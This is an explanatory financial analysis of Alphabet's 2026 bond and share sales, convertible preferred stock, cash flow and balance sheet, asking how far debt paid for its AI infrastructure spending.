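The retailer J.C. Penney filed for bankruptcy in 2020, 23 years after selling a century bond with a coupon of 7.625%. By then, a buyer who had paid face value had received about $175 in interest for every $100 lent. Even if that buyer recovered nothing in the bankruptcy, the return was a little over 5% a year. That was less than J.C. Penney had promised, but the buyer still made money on a bond that defaulted with 77 years left to run.

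If the bond's whole 0.70-point spread over gilts is compensation for the risk that Alphabet fails and pays nothing afterwards, it covers a chance of failure of about 0.7% a year. At that rate, a buyer could give Alphabet roughly even odds of surviving until 2126 and still expect to do as well as with gilts. In practice, buyers also want extra return for taking the risk and for holding a note that is harder to sell, so they presumably rate Alphabet's chances higher.

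Early interest payments are less reassuring to a fund that spends them on pensions. In 2056 the note will still have 70 years to run, and its modified duration will be about 16 if its yield is unchanged. Its holder will have nearly the full price at risk, whereas the 40-year dollar notes will be ten years from repayment.

Alex Ralph, a portfolio manager at Nedgroup Investments, raised a different objection, telling Bloomberg that century bonds "have a habit of calling the top of a market". Borrowers sold a record 40 or so in 1997, according to S&P data cited by City AM, but that was three years before the dot-com crash. They also had a tax reason to sell quickly. findvalue23 notes that in December 1995 the US Treasury had proposed ending the tax deduction for interest on bonds longer than 40 years. Borrowers have sold about nine century bonds a year over the past four decades, so some will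 precede any crash.

Ralph's point holds up better for the bond market itself. Borrowers like to fix rates for a century when rates are low, and their lenders lose money when rates rise. Austria sold a century bond in 2017 at a yield of 2.112%, and by February 2026 GlobalCapital found it trading at 58.60 per 100 of face value, though Austria had not missed a payment. Because the coupon was so low, far more of the bond's value came from distant payments, and its modified duration was about 42 when it was new. Alphabet's note is much less exposed to rising rates because its coupon is almost three times as high.

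## Later bonds and the June 2026 share sale

Alphabet sold about $64 billion of notes between May and November 2026, twice as much as in its February sale, and raised almost $50 billion in June by selling new shares.

### The bond sales from May to November

The dollar values below use exchange rates from around the time of each sale. The last column starts from the $31.5 billion raised in February.

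| Date | Notes | Value ($bn) | Total for 2026 so far ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May (closing) | €9.0bn | 10.5 | 42.0 |
| 11 May (closing) | C$8.5bn | 6.2 | 48.2 |
| 21 May (closing) | ¥576.5bn | 3.6 | 51.8 |
| 6 August | $25.0bn | 25.0 | 76.8 |
| 19 August | A$5.5bn | 3.9 | 80.7 |
| 2 November | €6.0bn | 6.7 | 87.4 |
| 12 November | HK$16.0bn | 2.0 | 89.4 |
| 12 November | S$2.28bn | 1.8 | 91.2 |
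| 19 November | C$6.0bn | 4.2 | 95.4 |

The company's accounts match these totals. By the end of June, Alphabet had issued $20.0 billion of dollar notes and $31.8 billion of foreign-currency notes in 2026. By the end of September, those figures had risen to $45 billion and $35.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). The August sale accounts for the $25 billion increase in dollar notes. The $4.0 billion increase in foreign-currency notes must come from Alphabet's first Australian dollar notes, which Tuoi Tre News' *Alphabet raises $3.9 billion in inaugural Australian dollar bond* (2026) valued at $3.89 billion.

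In its filing on the May closing, Alphabet (2026) put the Canadian notes at C$9.5 billion, but the four parts listed by Canadian Lawyer add up to C$8.5 billion, which matches the company's later accounts. Even at the lower figure, the sale was the largest corporate bond sale in Canadian history. The euro sale that closed the same day was Alphabet's largest in that currency, according to Proximo's *Alphabet raises $17bn in bonds* (2026).

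Borrowing in euros had become more expensive. The May notes have an average coupon of 3.90% and an average maturity of 13 years, compared with 3.44% and about 16 years for the November 2025 notes. Part of the increase came from wider spreads at the same maturities, according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026). Alphabet also paid a slightly larger new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower offers on a new bond over its existing ones. Investors ask for it because they could buy the old bonds instead, and because a large new supply tends to push prices down. The concession averaged 0.088 percentage points, up from 0.078 in the previous sale. On €9 billion, the full concession costs about €8 million a year.

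The yen notes have an average coupon of 2.65%, but they carry the same currency risk as the Swiss franc notes. In the November sales in Asia, the rate also depended on the currency. The ten-year notes yielded 5.20% in Hong Kong dollars and 3.40% in Singapore dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore Dollar Bond Sales* (2026). Hong Kong ties its currency to the US dollar, so its interest rates stay close to American ones. The Singapore dollar, like the franc, can rise against the US dollar.

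### The August sale and the July sell-off

In July, Alphabet raised its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. It also reported free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion for the second quarter, its first negative quarter since it went public in 2004. Its shares fell sharply. The new spending plan also helped trigger a sell-off in technology companies' bonds, according to *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out* (Dina, 2026). Alphabet's century bond lost value, spreads widened on a SpaceX bond, and investors gave a Meta data-centre financing a lukewarm response.

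When a company spends more, the price of its existing bonds can fall even if nobody doubts that it will repay them. Investors expect it to sell more bonds, and they will pay less for the old ones if they can soon buy new ones at a higher yield. The effect can spread to similar companies, because the same funds buy the debt of all the hyperscalers. Technology companies including Amazon, Meta and Oracle had sold about $194 billion of bonds by the end of July, 79% more than a year earlier, according to *Alphabet seeks up to $25 billion in latest AI-driven bond sale* (Mullick, 2026).

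Alphabet returned to the dollar market on 6 August, seeking $20–25 billion, and sold the full $25 billion.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $20bn | $25bn |
| Parts | 7 | 10 |
| Maturities | 3 to 40 years | 2 to 40 years |
| Peak orders | over $100bn | about $115bn |
| First spread on the 40-year notes | about 1.2 points | 1.55 points |
| Final spread on the 40-year notes | 0.95 points | 1.3 points |

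The banks cut the spread on the longest notes by about a quarter of a point in both sales, but they started from a higher spread in August. The extra 0.35 points cost Alphabet $3.5 million a year for every $1 billion of 40-year notes, or $140 million over their life. In November 2025, Alphabet had borrowed for 50 years at a spread of just 1.07 points. To attract buyers, it also offered higher yields than on some of its existing bonds, which had already lost value in July.

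Orders were still 4.6 times the amount on sale, so Alphabet could have borrowed more. The wider spread probably reflected the supply of technology bonds and doubts about AI spending more than fear that Alphabet would default. Moody's rated its notes Aa2 in November, the same as in 2011.

Alphabet told investors through its banks that it planned to sell dollar bonds twice a year, as it had in effect been doing since spring 2025. A known timetable probably helps fund managers set money aside for the next sale and gives holders of existing notes less reason to fear a surprise. The plan covers only the US market, and Alphabet sold notes in five other currencies over the next three and a half months.

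### Higher costs in the autumn

The Australian notes came less than two weeks after the August dollar sale. 中财网's *Alphabet首发55亿澳元债券 认购超180亿需求强劲* (2026) reported maturities of three to 20 years, orders of more than A$18 billion and a coupon of 6.9% on the longest notes. That may be the highest coupon Alphabet has paid, according to 中财网's *Alphabet首发澳元长债 20年期成本逼近7%* (2026). At the end of June, its highest was 6.125%, on the century bond. Much of the increase came from higher government bond yields. The 30-year US Treasury yield was at its highest since 2007.

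On 29 October, after Alphabet reported its third-quarter results, its shares lost around $500 billion in their largest one-day fall ever. *Alphabet seeks $6bn in bond market as doubts over AI investments grow* (Kitson, 2026) attributed the fall to slow growth in search and high spending. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026) reported that free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, although analysts had expected it to nearly break even.

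Four days later, on 2 November, Alphabet opened a euro sale in seven parts with maturities of two to 19 years. Free Press Journal's *Google Parent Alphabet Eyes Up To $3 Billion Bond Sale* later confirmed the final size as €6 billion. Orders exceeded €17.1 billion, according to 东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026), which forecast a higher spread on every part than in May. Spreads on Alphabet's older euro notes had widened by up to 0.6 points since the notes began trading.

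Order totals are a rough guide to demand, but Alphabet's euro note sales can be compared. In spring 2025, Alphabet received more than €30 billion of orders for €6.75 billion of notes, about 4.4 times the amount on sale. In November 2026, orders were about 2.9 times the amount on sale, even though the notes offered higher spreads.

Investors in its dollar notes had lost money too. On the day of the euro sale, Alphabet's 4.1% notes due in 2031, sold in February, traded at about 95.43 per 100 of face value. That price implies a yield of about 5.3%, so Alphabet would have paid an interest rate more than a percentage point higher than in February on a similar five-year loan.

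The Asian sales on 12 November were small by Alphabet's standards, but they raised more than the $3 billion reported beforehand. AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) reported early orders of about $5 billion, including some from the banks arranging the sale, so the total overstated outside demand. When the banks set the final terms, orders exceeded HK$32.5 billion and S$4 billion, roughly twice the amounts on sale, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)首次发行港元及新加坡元债券 筹资近40亿美元拓宽AI融资渠道* (2026). The banks cut the spreads by 0.20 to 0.30 percentage points from their first figures. A week later, Alphabet sold another C$6 billion of notes in Canada.

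Including the 2025 notes, Alphabet had now borrowed about $133 billion in nine currencies in under 20 months.

### The June share sale

In June 2026, Alphabet also raised money by selling shares. It sold equal numbers of its two listed classes of ordinary shares: Class A, which carries one vote per share, and Class C, which carries none.

| Part | What Alphabet sold | Net proceeds ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
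| Public offering, 4 June | 29 million Class A shares at $355.20 and 29 million Class C shares at $351.80 | 20.5 |
| Private placement, 4 June | 14 million shares of each class to Berkshire Hathaway | 10.0 |
| Convertible preferred stock, 5 June | 385 million depositary shares at $50 | 19.0 |
| Gradual sales programme, from 1 June | up to $40 billion of ordinary shares | none by 30 June |
| Total received | | 49.5 |

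Banks underwrote the public offering. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment group built by Warren Buffett, bought its shares directly from Alphabet and appears to have paid about the same price as the public, based on the proceeds. Together, the two sales increased the number of Alphabet shares by about 0.7%.

The gradual programme, an at-the-market programme, lets Alphabet sell new shares on the stock exchange in small amounts at the market price, with no obligation to sell any. The money is mainly for the taxes due when employees receive shares as part of their pay. Alphabet normally holds back some of those shares and pays the tax in cash on the employee's behalf. Its net payments related to share awards were $12.1 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $5.7 billion a year earlier. By selling as many new shares as it holds back, Alphabet could cover this bill without using its own cash.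 At the first-half rate, $40 billion would cover about 20 months of these payments.

Several press reports put the June sale at nearly $85 billion. Dina wrote that Alphabet "raised" that amount in June, and Mullick wrote that it had "secured" the money. BNN Bloomberg gave the exact figure, $84.75 billion, and more carefully called it the size of the equity offerings. The figure must include the $40 billion programme, from which Alphabet had sold nothing by the end of June.

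Without that programme, the press total is $44.75 billion, about $5 billion less than Alphabet received. The difference probably comes from an option, common in American share sales, that lets the banks buy up to 15% more than the announced amount. The announced sales to the public, which exclude Berkshire's $10 billion, came to $34.75 billion. Adding 15% gives just under $40 billion, which is consistent with the $39.5 billion Alphabet received from these sales after fees.

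### How the preferred stock converts

The third part of the sale was mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and must convert into ordinary shares around 15 May 2029. Each preferred share has a face value of $1,000 and pays 6.25%, or $62.50, a year. Investors bought $50 depositary shares, each representing one-twentieth of a preferred share. Half of the preferred shares convert into Class A shares and half into Class C.

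The number of ordinary shares that holders receive depends on the average share price over 20 trading days shortly before conversion. For a preferred share that converts into Class A shares at an average price *P*, the number is

- 2.8160 if *P* is $355.11 or less
- $1,000 / *P* if *P* is between $355.11 and $444.05
- 2.2520 if *P* is $444.05 or more.

The lower price is almost exactly what the public paid for Class A shares in June, and the upper one is 25% higher. The table compares one preferred share with $1,000 of Class A shares bought in the public offering, excluding dividends.

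| Class A price in May 2029 | Shares received | Value of one preferred share | Value of $1,000 of Class A shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 2.8160 | $704 | $704 |
| $300 | 2.8160 | $845 | $845 |
| $400 | 2.5000 | $1,000 | $1,126 |
| $444.05 | 2.2520 | $1,000 | $1,250 |
| $500 | 2.2520 | $1,126 | $1,408 |
| $600 | 2.2520 | $1,351 | $1,689 |

Despite its fixed dividend, the preferred stock is much riskier than a bond. If the share price falls, its holders lose as much as ordinary shareholders do, and Alphabet never has to return their $1,000. If the price rises, they miss the first 25% of the gain and receive about four-fifths of any value above that. In exchange, they collect about $184 in dividends by May 2029, compared with about $7 on the equivalent ordinary shares at the current dividend. With dividends included, the preferred stock does better than the ordinary shares below a break-even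 share price of about $418.

The result is the reverse for Alphabet's existing shareholders. If the price ends above $418, the company will have raised the money more cheaply than by selling ordinary shares in June, because it will issue fewer of them, but it will have paid more if the price ends below that. The dividends cost about $1.2 billion a year, though Alphabet may pay them in shares. On conversion, it will issue between 44 million and 54 million ordinary shares, at most 0.45% of those outstanding at the end of June.

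Alphabet also paid financial institutions $1.0 billion for capped calls, options that let it receive some of its own shares when the preferred stock converts. The options offset part of the cost of issuing shares if the share price is high. The protection stops growing once the Class A price reaches $532.67, 50% above the June price. If the protection starts at $444.05, the share price at which the preferred stockholders begin to gain, the options could return at most about $3.8 billion.

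### Why sell shares when debt is cheap?

Alphabet said it would use the $49.5 billion for general corporate needs, including capital expenditure "to scale AI infrastructure and global compute". It could have borrowed this money instead. It raised $56.2 billion from debt in the first half of 2026, and the August orders suggest that lenders would have lent more.

Shares require much smaller yearly payments than bonds, but they also give the new shareholders part of all future profits. At the current dividend of 22 cents a quarter, the 86 million ordinary shares sold in June cost Alphabet about $76 million a year in dividends. Interest on the same $30.5 billion in notes would cost almost $1.5 billion a year at the 4.80% average coupon of February's dollar notes. If operating profit for the first half of 2026 is doubled to estimate a full year and taxed at 19%, every $100 of shares sold in June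 carried a claim on about $3 of yearly profit. The $4.80 of interest on $100 of notes is tax-deductible, so it costs about $3.80 after tax. If profit grew by 15% a year, the shareholders' claim would exceed that after-tax interest within two years and keep growing.

Existing shareholders would therefore have done better with debt if the spending on AI pays off, but the share sale will leave them better off if it disappoints, because the new shareholders bear part of the loss and Alphabet owes no fixed payments on the ordinary shares it sold. Akoner's argument that Alphabet used the century bond to pass on some of the uncertainty about AI returns applies much better to the June sale.

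New shares also make further borrowing easier. They add cash without adding debt, which makes lenders safer and helps protect the credit rating. The June sale also drew on different investors at a time when bond funds were asking for higher spreads and may have been near their limits for a single company. It probably helped a little with the August bond sale two months later.

Alphabet also got a good price. In the first half of 2025 it bought back 164 million shares at an average of about $174. A year later it sold 86 million at about twice that price. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, although its board had authorised another $69.5 billion of buybacks.

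The sale can also be read less favourably. A company knows more about its prospects than outside investors do, so they may suspect that it is selling shares because it thinks the price is high. The timing gives that suspicion some support. Alphabet sold the shares in early June, when the second quarter was two-thirds over. In July it reported the first negative free cash flow and raised its spending forecast, and the shares fell. Alphabet had warned that infrastructure spending would put pressure on free cash flow, but the June buyers did not have the July figures.

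Another worrying interpretation is that Alphabet expected to need more money than it could comfortably borrow. The $40 billion programme is some evidence for this, because it replaces cash from the business that used to cover a routine cost of paying employees. But Alphabet has not committed to using the programme, and the June sale was small for a company of its size. Even after the preferred stock converts, the new shares will have added less than 1.2% to the total.

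Meta announced a similar plan in October to sell up to $97.5 billion of stock. Like Alphabet's $84.75 billion plan, it included a programme of gradual sales, which in Meta's case was worth up to $60 billion. The other $37.5 billion was to come from immediate sales, according to BNN Bloomberg.

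## How much of the AI spending debt has paid for

From January to September 2026, Alphabet sold about $81 billion of notes and raised $62 billion by selling shares. In the same period, it spent $132.0 billion on capital expenditure and generated $127.1 billion of operating cash flow. That cash flow could have paid for 96% of the new servers and data centres, leaving a shortfall of $4.8 billion. The note and share sales raised about 30 times that amount.

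Whether the word "debt-funded" fits depends on what else Alphabet did with its cash.

### Sources and uses of cash, January to June 2026

The table rearranges Alphabet's cash flow statement for the first half of the year so that the two sides balance. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| Money in | $bn | Money out | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 | Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
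| New debt | 56.2 | Added to cash and marketable securities | 35.0 |
| New shares | 49.6 | Acquisitions and intangible assets | 33.7 |
| Sales of stakes in subsidiaries | 3.8 | Purchases of stakes in private companies | 22.1 |
| Sales of stakes in private companies | 1.7 | Payments related to share awards | 12.1 |
| | | Debt repayments | 5.3 |
| | | Dividends | 5.2 |
| | | Other | 2.2 |
| Total | 196.1 | Total | 196.1 |

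(The figure for new shares is slightly above the $49.5 billion given earlier, probably because Alphabet had not yet paid all the costs of the sale.)

Over the half-year, Alphabet's operating cash flow exceeded its capital expenditure by $4.3 billion, so its need for outside money came from its other uses of cash. It spent $55.7 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, almost exactly what it borrowed, so saying that the debt funded these deals would be about as accurate as saying that it funded data centres.

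Most of the acquisition money went on Wiz, the cloud security company, and had little to do with building AI capacity. But most of what Alphabet acquired with Intersect, the energy and data-centre developer, was property and equipment, which would have counted as capital expenditure if Alphabet had built it. Some of the private stakes, such as the one in the AI developer Anthropic, are also part of the AI effort in a broad sense. Capital expenditure is therefore only a rough measure of AI spending, since it excludes these investments but includes servers for Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud storage.

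Alphabet also put $35.0 billion into its reserve of cash and marketable securities. The reserve on its balance sheet rose by about $80 billion more than that, from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion, mostly because of changes in the value and classification of shares Alphabet owned.

Suppliers also provided some funding. At the end of June, Alphabet owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Capital expenditure counts only cash payments, so in those 12 months Alphabet received $18.5 billion more property and equipment than its capital expenditure shows. These bills usually fall due within months and will count as capital expenditure when Alphabet pays them.

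### Free cash flow turns negative

The quarterly figures show how quickly Alphabet's surplus disappeared.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capital expenditure ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Free cash flow in the third quarter was $33.5 billion lower than a year earlier. Higher capital expenditure accounts for $27.4 billion of the drop, and lower operating cash flow for the other $6.1 billion.

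Operating cash flow fell even though operating income rose 30% to $40.6 billion. In *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, Rijo (2026) attributes the fall to working capital, the money a company has tied up in unpaid customer bills, inventory and prepayments, less what it owes its suppliers. A sale adds to profit at once but brings in no cash until the customer pays, and a company pays for inventory before it earns anything from it. Changes in working capital added $3.8 billion to Alphabet's cash in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they absorbed $17.4 billion, including $3.9 billion in unpaid customer bills, $3.7 billion in tax payments and $3.2 billion in inventory.

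Alphabet's inventory, previously negligible, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Rijo notes that the earnings release did not explain why. It is probably because Google now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has to buy or make the hardware before customers pay for it. The build-up used $11.0 billion of cash over nine months. Without it, free cash flow for the period would have been about $6 billion instead of minus $4.8 billion. If the systems sell, Alphabet should recover this money much sooner than money spent on a data centre.

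According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), the third-quarter filing also records a $5.2 billion payment of the European Union's fine over Android, Google's mobile operating system. If Alphabet paid all of it that quarter out of operating cash flow, the shortfall without the fine would have been about $3.9 billion.

Neither item changes the direction. Capital expenditure rose by $6.4 billion between the second and third quarters, while year-over-year growth in operating cash flow slowed to 13% in the first nine months, from 31% in 2025 as a whole.

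### Why nobody can trace a bond to a server

Suppose a company with an empty bank account receives $60 million from customers and $40 million from a bond, then spends $50 million on servers and $50 million on buying a smaller rival. A critic could say the bond paid for $40 million of the servers. The finance chief could reply that customers paid for all of them and the bond helped buy the rival. An accountant who split each payment in proportion would say the bond paid for $20 million of the servers. The bank statement is consistent with all three answers because the borrowed money and the customers' money were mixed in one account.

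The timing of the borrowing doesn't show what the debt paid for either. Alphabet's February notes raised slightly less than it spent on acquisitions that quarter, which would suggest that they paid for Wiz. But Alphabet had agreed to buy Wiz long before and had enough cash to pay for it without the notes.

Some data-centre debt can be traced to a specific site. For example, a developer can set up a separate company that owns one site, borrows against it and repays its lenders from the rent. Alphabet's notes are not tied to particular sites. Even when a loan is tied to a building, it may only have freed the owner's cash for something else. How much difference borrowing made depends on what the company would have done without it.

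### Three ways to measure debt's share

The narrowest method is to count only the shortfall, the part of capital expenditure that operating cash flow could not cover. The shortfall was zero for the first half of 2026 and $4.8 billion, or 4% of capital expenditure, for the nine months to September. Debt may not have covered all of it, because Alphabet also sold shares.

This method is the most favourable to Alphabet, partly because it offsets the later shortfalls with the first quarter's surplus. Alphabet had other expenses to cover with that surplus, above all the acquisition of Wiz. The second and third quarters alone had a combined shortfall of $14.9 billion, or 15% of their capital expenditure.

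The method also assumes that Alphabet spends its cash on servers before anything else. In practice, it could hardly skip the dividend or the taxes due when employees receive shares. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, so accountants add that expense ($14.7 billion in the first half) back to profit when they calculate operating cash flow. The cash that Alphabet does pay in connection with the awards is easy to overlook because it is recorded under financing and doesn't reduce free cash flow. If Alphabet sets aside its dividends and these payments first, it has $67.6 billion left for capital expenditure in the first half, which is $13.0 billion, or 16%, less than it spent.

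Another method pools all the money that came in and assumes that the same mix funded every use. In the first half, the pool was 43% operating cash flow, 29% new debt and 25% share sales. Debt would then have paid for $23.1 billion of the $80.6 billion in capital expenditure, and for 29% of both the Wiz acquisition and the addition to the reserve. Over nine months, debt made up about 31% of the money from these three main sources.

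Money that Alphabet borrowed and kept in reserve has not paid for anything yet, so debt's share of what Alphabet paid out depends on how much of the $35.0 billion added to the reserve was borrowed. That share is 13% if all of the addition was borrowed and 35% if none of it was.

The remaining method compares what happened with what would have happened if Alphabet had not borrowed. Without the $56.2 billion of new debt, and with everything else unchanged, the reserve would have fallen by $21.2 billion in the first half instead of growing by $35.0 billion. Alphabet would still have had about $106 billion at the end of June, before any changes in the value of its securities. By this test, debt paid for none of the capital expenditure, because Alphabet could have afforded all the same purchases without borrowing.

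| Method | Debt's part in capital expenditure, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shortfall after capital expenditure alone | none |
| Shortfall after dividends and share-award payments as well | at most $13.0bn (16%) |
| Equal mix of all money received | $23.1bn (29%) |
| Comparison with no borrowing | none |
| All new debt assigned to capital expenditure | $56.2bn (70%) |

The last row is an upper limit, and it is hard to defend, because money from customers and shareholders would then have had to cover all the acquisitions, private stakes and savings. Even at that limit, $24.4 billion of capital expenditure would have come from sources other than debt.

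The comparison with no borrowing is the most useful of these because it shows whether the debt made a difference, but its result depends on the June share sale. With neither new debt nor new shares, the reserve would have dropped to about $56 billion by the end of June. The third quarter's negative free cash flow would have reduced it to about $47 billion. Alphabet's forecast for the year implies another $63–73 billion of capital expenditure in the fourth quarter. If operating cash flow were between its third-quarter level and its level a year earlier, and dividends and share-award payments continued at the first-half rate, Alphabet would have ended 2026 with between zero and $19 billion. This estimate assumes that Alphabet bought no more stakes in private companies and sold none of the shares that had gained so much in value.

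Alphabet could therefore have managed in 2026 with either the share sales or the debt alone, but it could hardly have managed without either. With only the share sales, it would have finished the year with roughly $60–80 billion, compared with $95.7 billion at the end of 2024.

Without the money it raised, Alphabet might have built more slowly or passed up an acquisition to protect its reserve. It increased its spending forecast in July, after selling $52 billion of notes and almost $50 billion of shares, but this doesn't show that the sales caused the increase. Alphabet could equally have raised the money because it already expected to spend more.

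Alphabet's need for a reserve had also grown. By the end of September, it had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet begun, Rijo reports. Its purchase commitments and similar obligations had been $149.1 billion at the end of 2025. Most of the payments are due well in the future, but these contracts give Alphabet good reason to borrow before it is short of cash.

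### The halt in buybacks

Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. Rijo reports that it bought none in the third quarter either. This saving is visible in a comparison with the year before, but not in the table of sources and uses, which includes only money that moved.

| | First half of 2025 ($bn) | First half of 2026 ($bn) | Extra cash ($bn) |
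|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 63.9 | 84.9 | 21.0 |
| New debt minus repayments | 13.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| New shares | 0 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Share buybacks | −28.3 | 0 | 28.3 |

These four changes gave Alphabet about $137 billion more than it had in the first half of 2025. Shareholders supplied 57% of the increase by buying new shares or going without buybacks, and lenders supplied 28%. The extra cash went mainly to capital expenditure (up $41.0 billion), the reserve (up $38.5 billion), acquisitions (up $33.3 billion) and private stakes (up $19.7 billion).

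Growth in operating cash flow covered only about half of the growth in capital expenditure, compared with the 96% for the nine months as a whole. Cash from its business still pays for most of Alphabet's spending, but the latest increases have relied heavily on outside money.

The technology analyst Luke Lango wrote that Alphabet was "funding the AI buildout with shareholders' money instead of its own cash" (quoted in Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). This describes the additional money since 2025 more accurately than "debt-funded" does, but it goes too far as a description of all the funding, because operating cash flow was still the largest single source in 2026.

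Stopping buybacks is the easiest way for a company to find cash, because it needs no lenders, pays no interest, and can resume buybacks whenever it likes. At the 2025 rate of about $13 billion a quarter, the halt saved Alphabet around $40 billion by the end of September, more than eight times its negative free cash flow for the period. Alphabet can't cut buybacks below zero, so the money for any further increase in spending has to come from the business, the reserve, lenders or new shareholders.

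The halt in buybacks also dilutes existing shareholders. Buybacks had more than offset the shares that Alphabet gives its employees, so the total number of shares fell by 107 million in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it rose by 142 million. Alphabet sold 86 million of those in June, and nearly all the rest went to employees. Each existing share therefore represents a slightly smaller part of the company, but shareholders also have an interest in whatever Alphabet bought with the cash it kept.

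Alphabet sold another $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, probably through its $40 billion programme of gradual sales to cover taxes on employees' shares. If so, it used almost a third of the programme in three months and sold twice as much as it had been paying each quarter in connection with share awards.

### The rising forecast

By July, Alphabet had twice raised its February forecast of 2026 capital expenditure, to $195–205 billion. The midpoint of the new range was about $12 billion above the average analyst forecast just before the July announcement, which S&P Global (2026) put at $187.8 billion. The planned split between servers and everything else had not changed since February.

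Alphabet also warned in July that it would rent more computing capacity from other cloud companies, which costs more than using its own, because it could not build fast enough. Such rent is generally an operating cost, so it widens the shortfall by reducing operating cash flow rather than by adding to capital expenditure.

Alphabet confirmed its 2026 forecast in October. Adding the fourth-quarter estimates above to the first nine months gives full-year free cash flow of between minus $15 billion and minus $36 billion. By the shortfall method, outside money or the reserve would then have covered 8–17% of 2026 capital expenditure, up from 4% at the end of September. Under the February forecast, another year of growth at the 2025 rate would still have left a surplus of about $37 billion.

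Alphabet has said less about 2027. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in October that capital expenditure would increase significantly and that details would come with the fourth-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Gerut gave an expected figure of $300 billion, which remains an estimate because Alphabet has not published a range. That figure was already circulating before the July results, when 李, in *谷歌重磅财报夜，Capex指引有望上调？*, reported that Deutsche Bank had raised its 2027 forecast from $250 billion to about $325 billion and expected $365–370 billion in 2028.

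Spending on that scale would change how much of its capital expenditure Alphabet could fund from operating cash flow. If operating cash flow reaches about $175 billion in 2026 and grows by 13% in 2027, as it did in the first nine months of 2026, it would come to $198 billion. Capital expenditure of $300 billion would then leave a gap of $102 billion, about a third of the total. At Deutsche Bank's figure, the gap would be $127 billion. Operating cash flow would have to grow by about 71% in one year to cover $300 billion.

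Alphabet could fill part of such a gap from the money it put aside in 2026. Some of the notes it sold this year would then pay for data centres, but only when it spends that money.

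## What the borrowing did to the balance sheet and credit standing

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026. Its net cash, by the usual measure, also rose because its cash and marketable securities grew by more than its debt. But the increase in net cash came from SpaceX shares that Alphabet could not yet sell.

The figures below come from Alphabet's balance sheets for March and June. Debt includes the $2.0 billion of notes due within a year.

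| $bn | 31 December 2025 | 31 March 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | 126.8 | 126.8 | 242.5 |
| of which listed shares | 6.3 | about 6 | 87.1 |
| Debt | 48.5 | 79.5 | 100.2 |
| Net cash, with listed shares | 78.3 | 47.3 | 142.3 |
| Net cash, without listed shares | 72.0 | about 41 | 55.2 |
| Shareholders' equity | 415.3 | 478.7 | 640.5 |
| Total assets | 595.3 | 703.9 | 922.0 |

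(The value of the listed shares in March is an estimate, based on the very small gains Alphabet recorded on them that quarter.)

Alphabet's total assets had passed $1 trillion by the end of September, according to Rijo. The company received $28.7 billion from new notes in the third quarter. If it also repaid the $2.0 billion due in 2026 and exchange rates barely moved, its debt was about $127 billion at the end of the quarter. The November sales would have raised that to about $142 billion.

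### What February changed

Long-term debt grew by $31.0 billion, or two-thirds, in the first quarter, nearly all of it from the February notes. Cash and marketable securities were almost unchanged, down $3 million, because Alphabet spent slightly more on acquisitions than the notes had raised. Net cash therefore fell by about $31 billion.

The notes did not cause that fall in net cash. Borrowing raises cash and debt by the same amount, so net cash stays the same until the company spends the money. If Alphabet had bought Wiz and Intersect from its reserve, it would have finished March with about $95 billion of cash and securities and $48 billion of debt, and its net cash would still have been about $47 billion. Borrowing let Alphabet keep a larger reserve, for about $1.4 billion a year in interest.

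### The SpaceX shares

SpaceX shares began trading publicly in the second quarter, and Alphabet now counts most of its stake as marketable securities. At the end of June, the reserve included $87.1 billion of listed shares, of which $80.0 billion were SpaceX shares under short-term restrictions on sale. Alphabet recorded another $14.1 billion of SpaceX shares outside the reserve because their sale restrictions can last until the third quarter of 2027.

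Alphabet had $155.4 billion of cash, government bonds and other interest-bearing securities, not counting the listed shares it owns. On that basis, its net cash fell by $17 billion in the first half of the year, but it rose by $64 billion if the shares are included.

The June share sale supplied most of Alphabet's remaining net cash. Without the $49.6 billion it raised, net cash excluding listed shares would have been only about $6 billion. In its presentation to the buyers, Alphabet called a strong balance sheet "a strategic advantage" and said it would fund its investments in a "balanced way", from operating cash flow, debt and the share sale.

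Net cash on the stricter measure was probably around $50 billion at the end of September. This estimate starts from the June figure, subtracts the quarter's free cash flow deficit, dividends and typical payments related to employees' shares, and adds the $12.4 billion Alphabet raised from further share sales. Any new purchases of stakes in private companies would lower the estimate.

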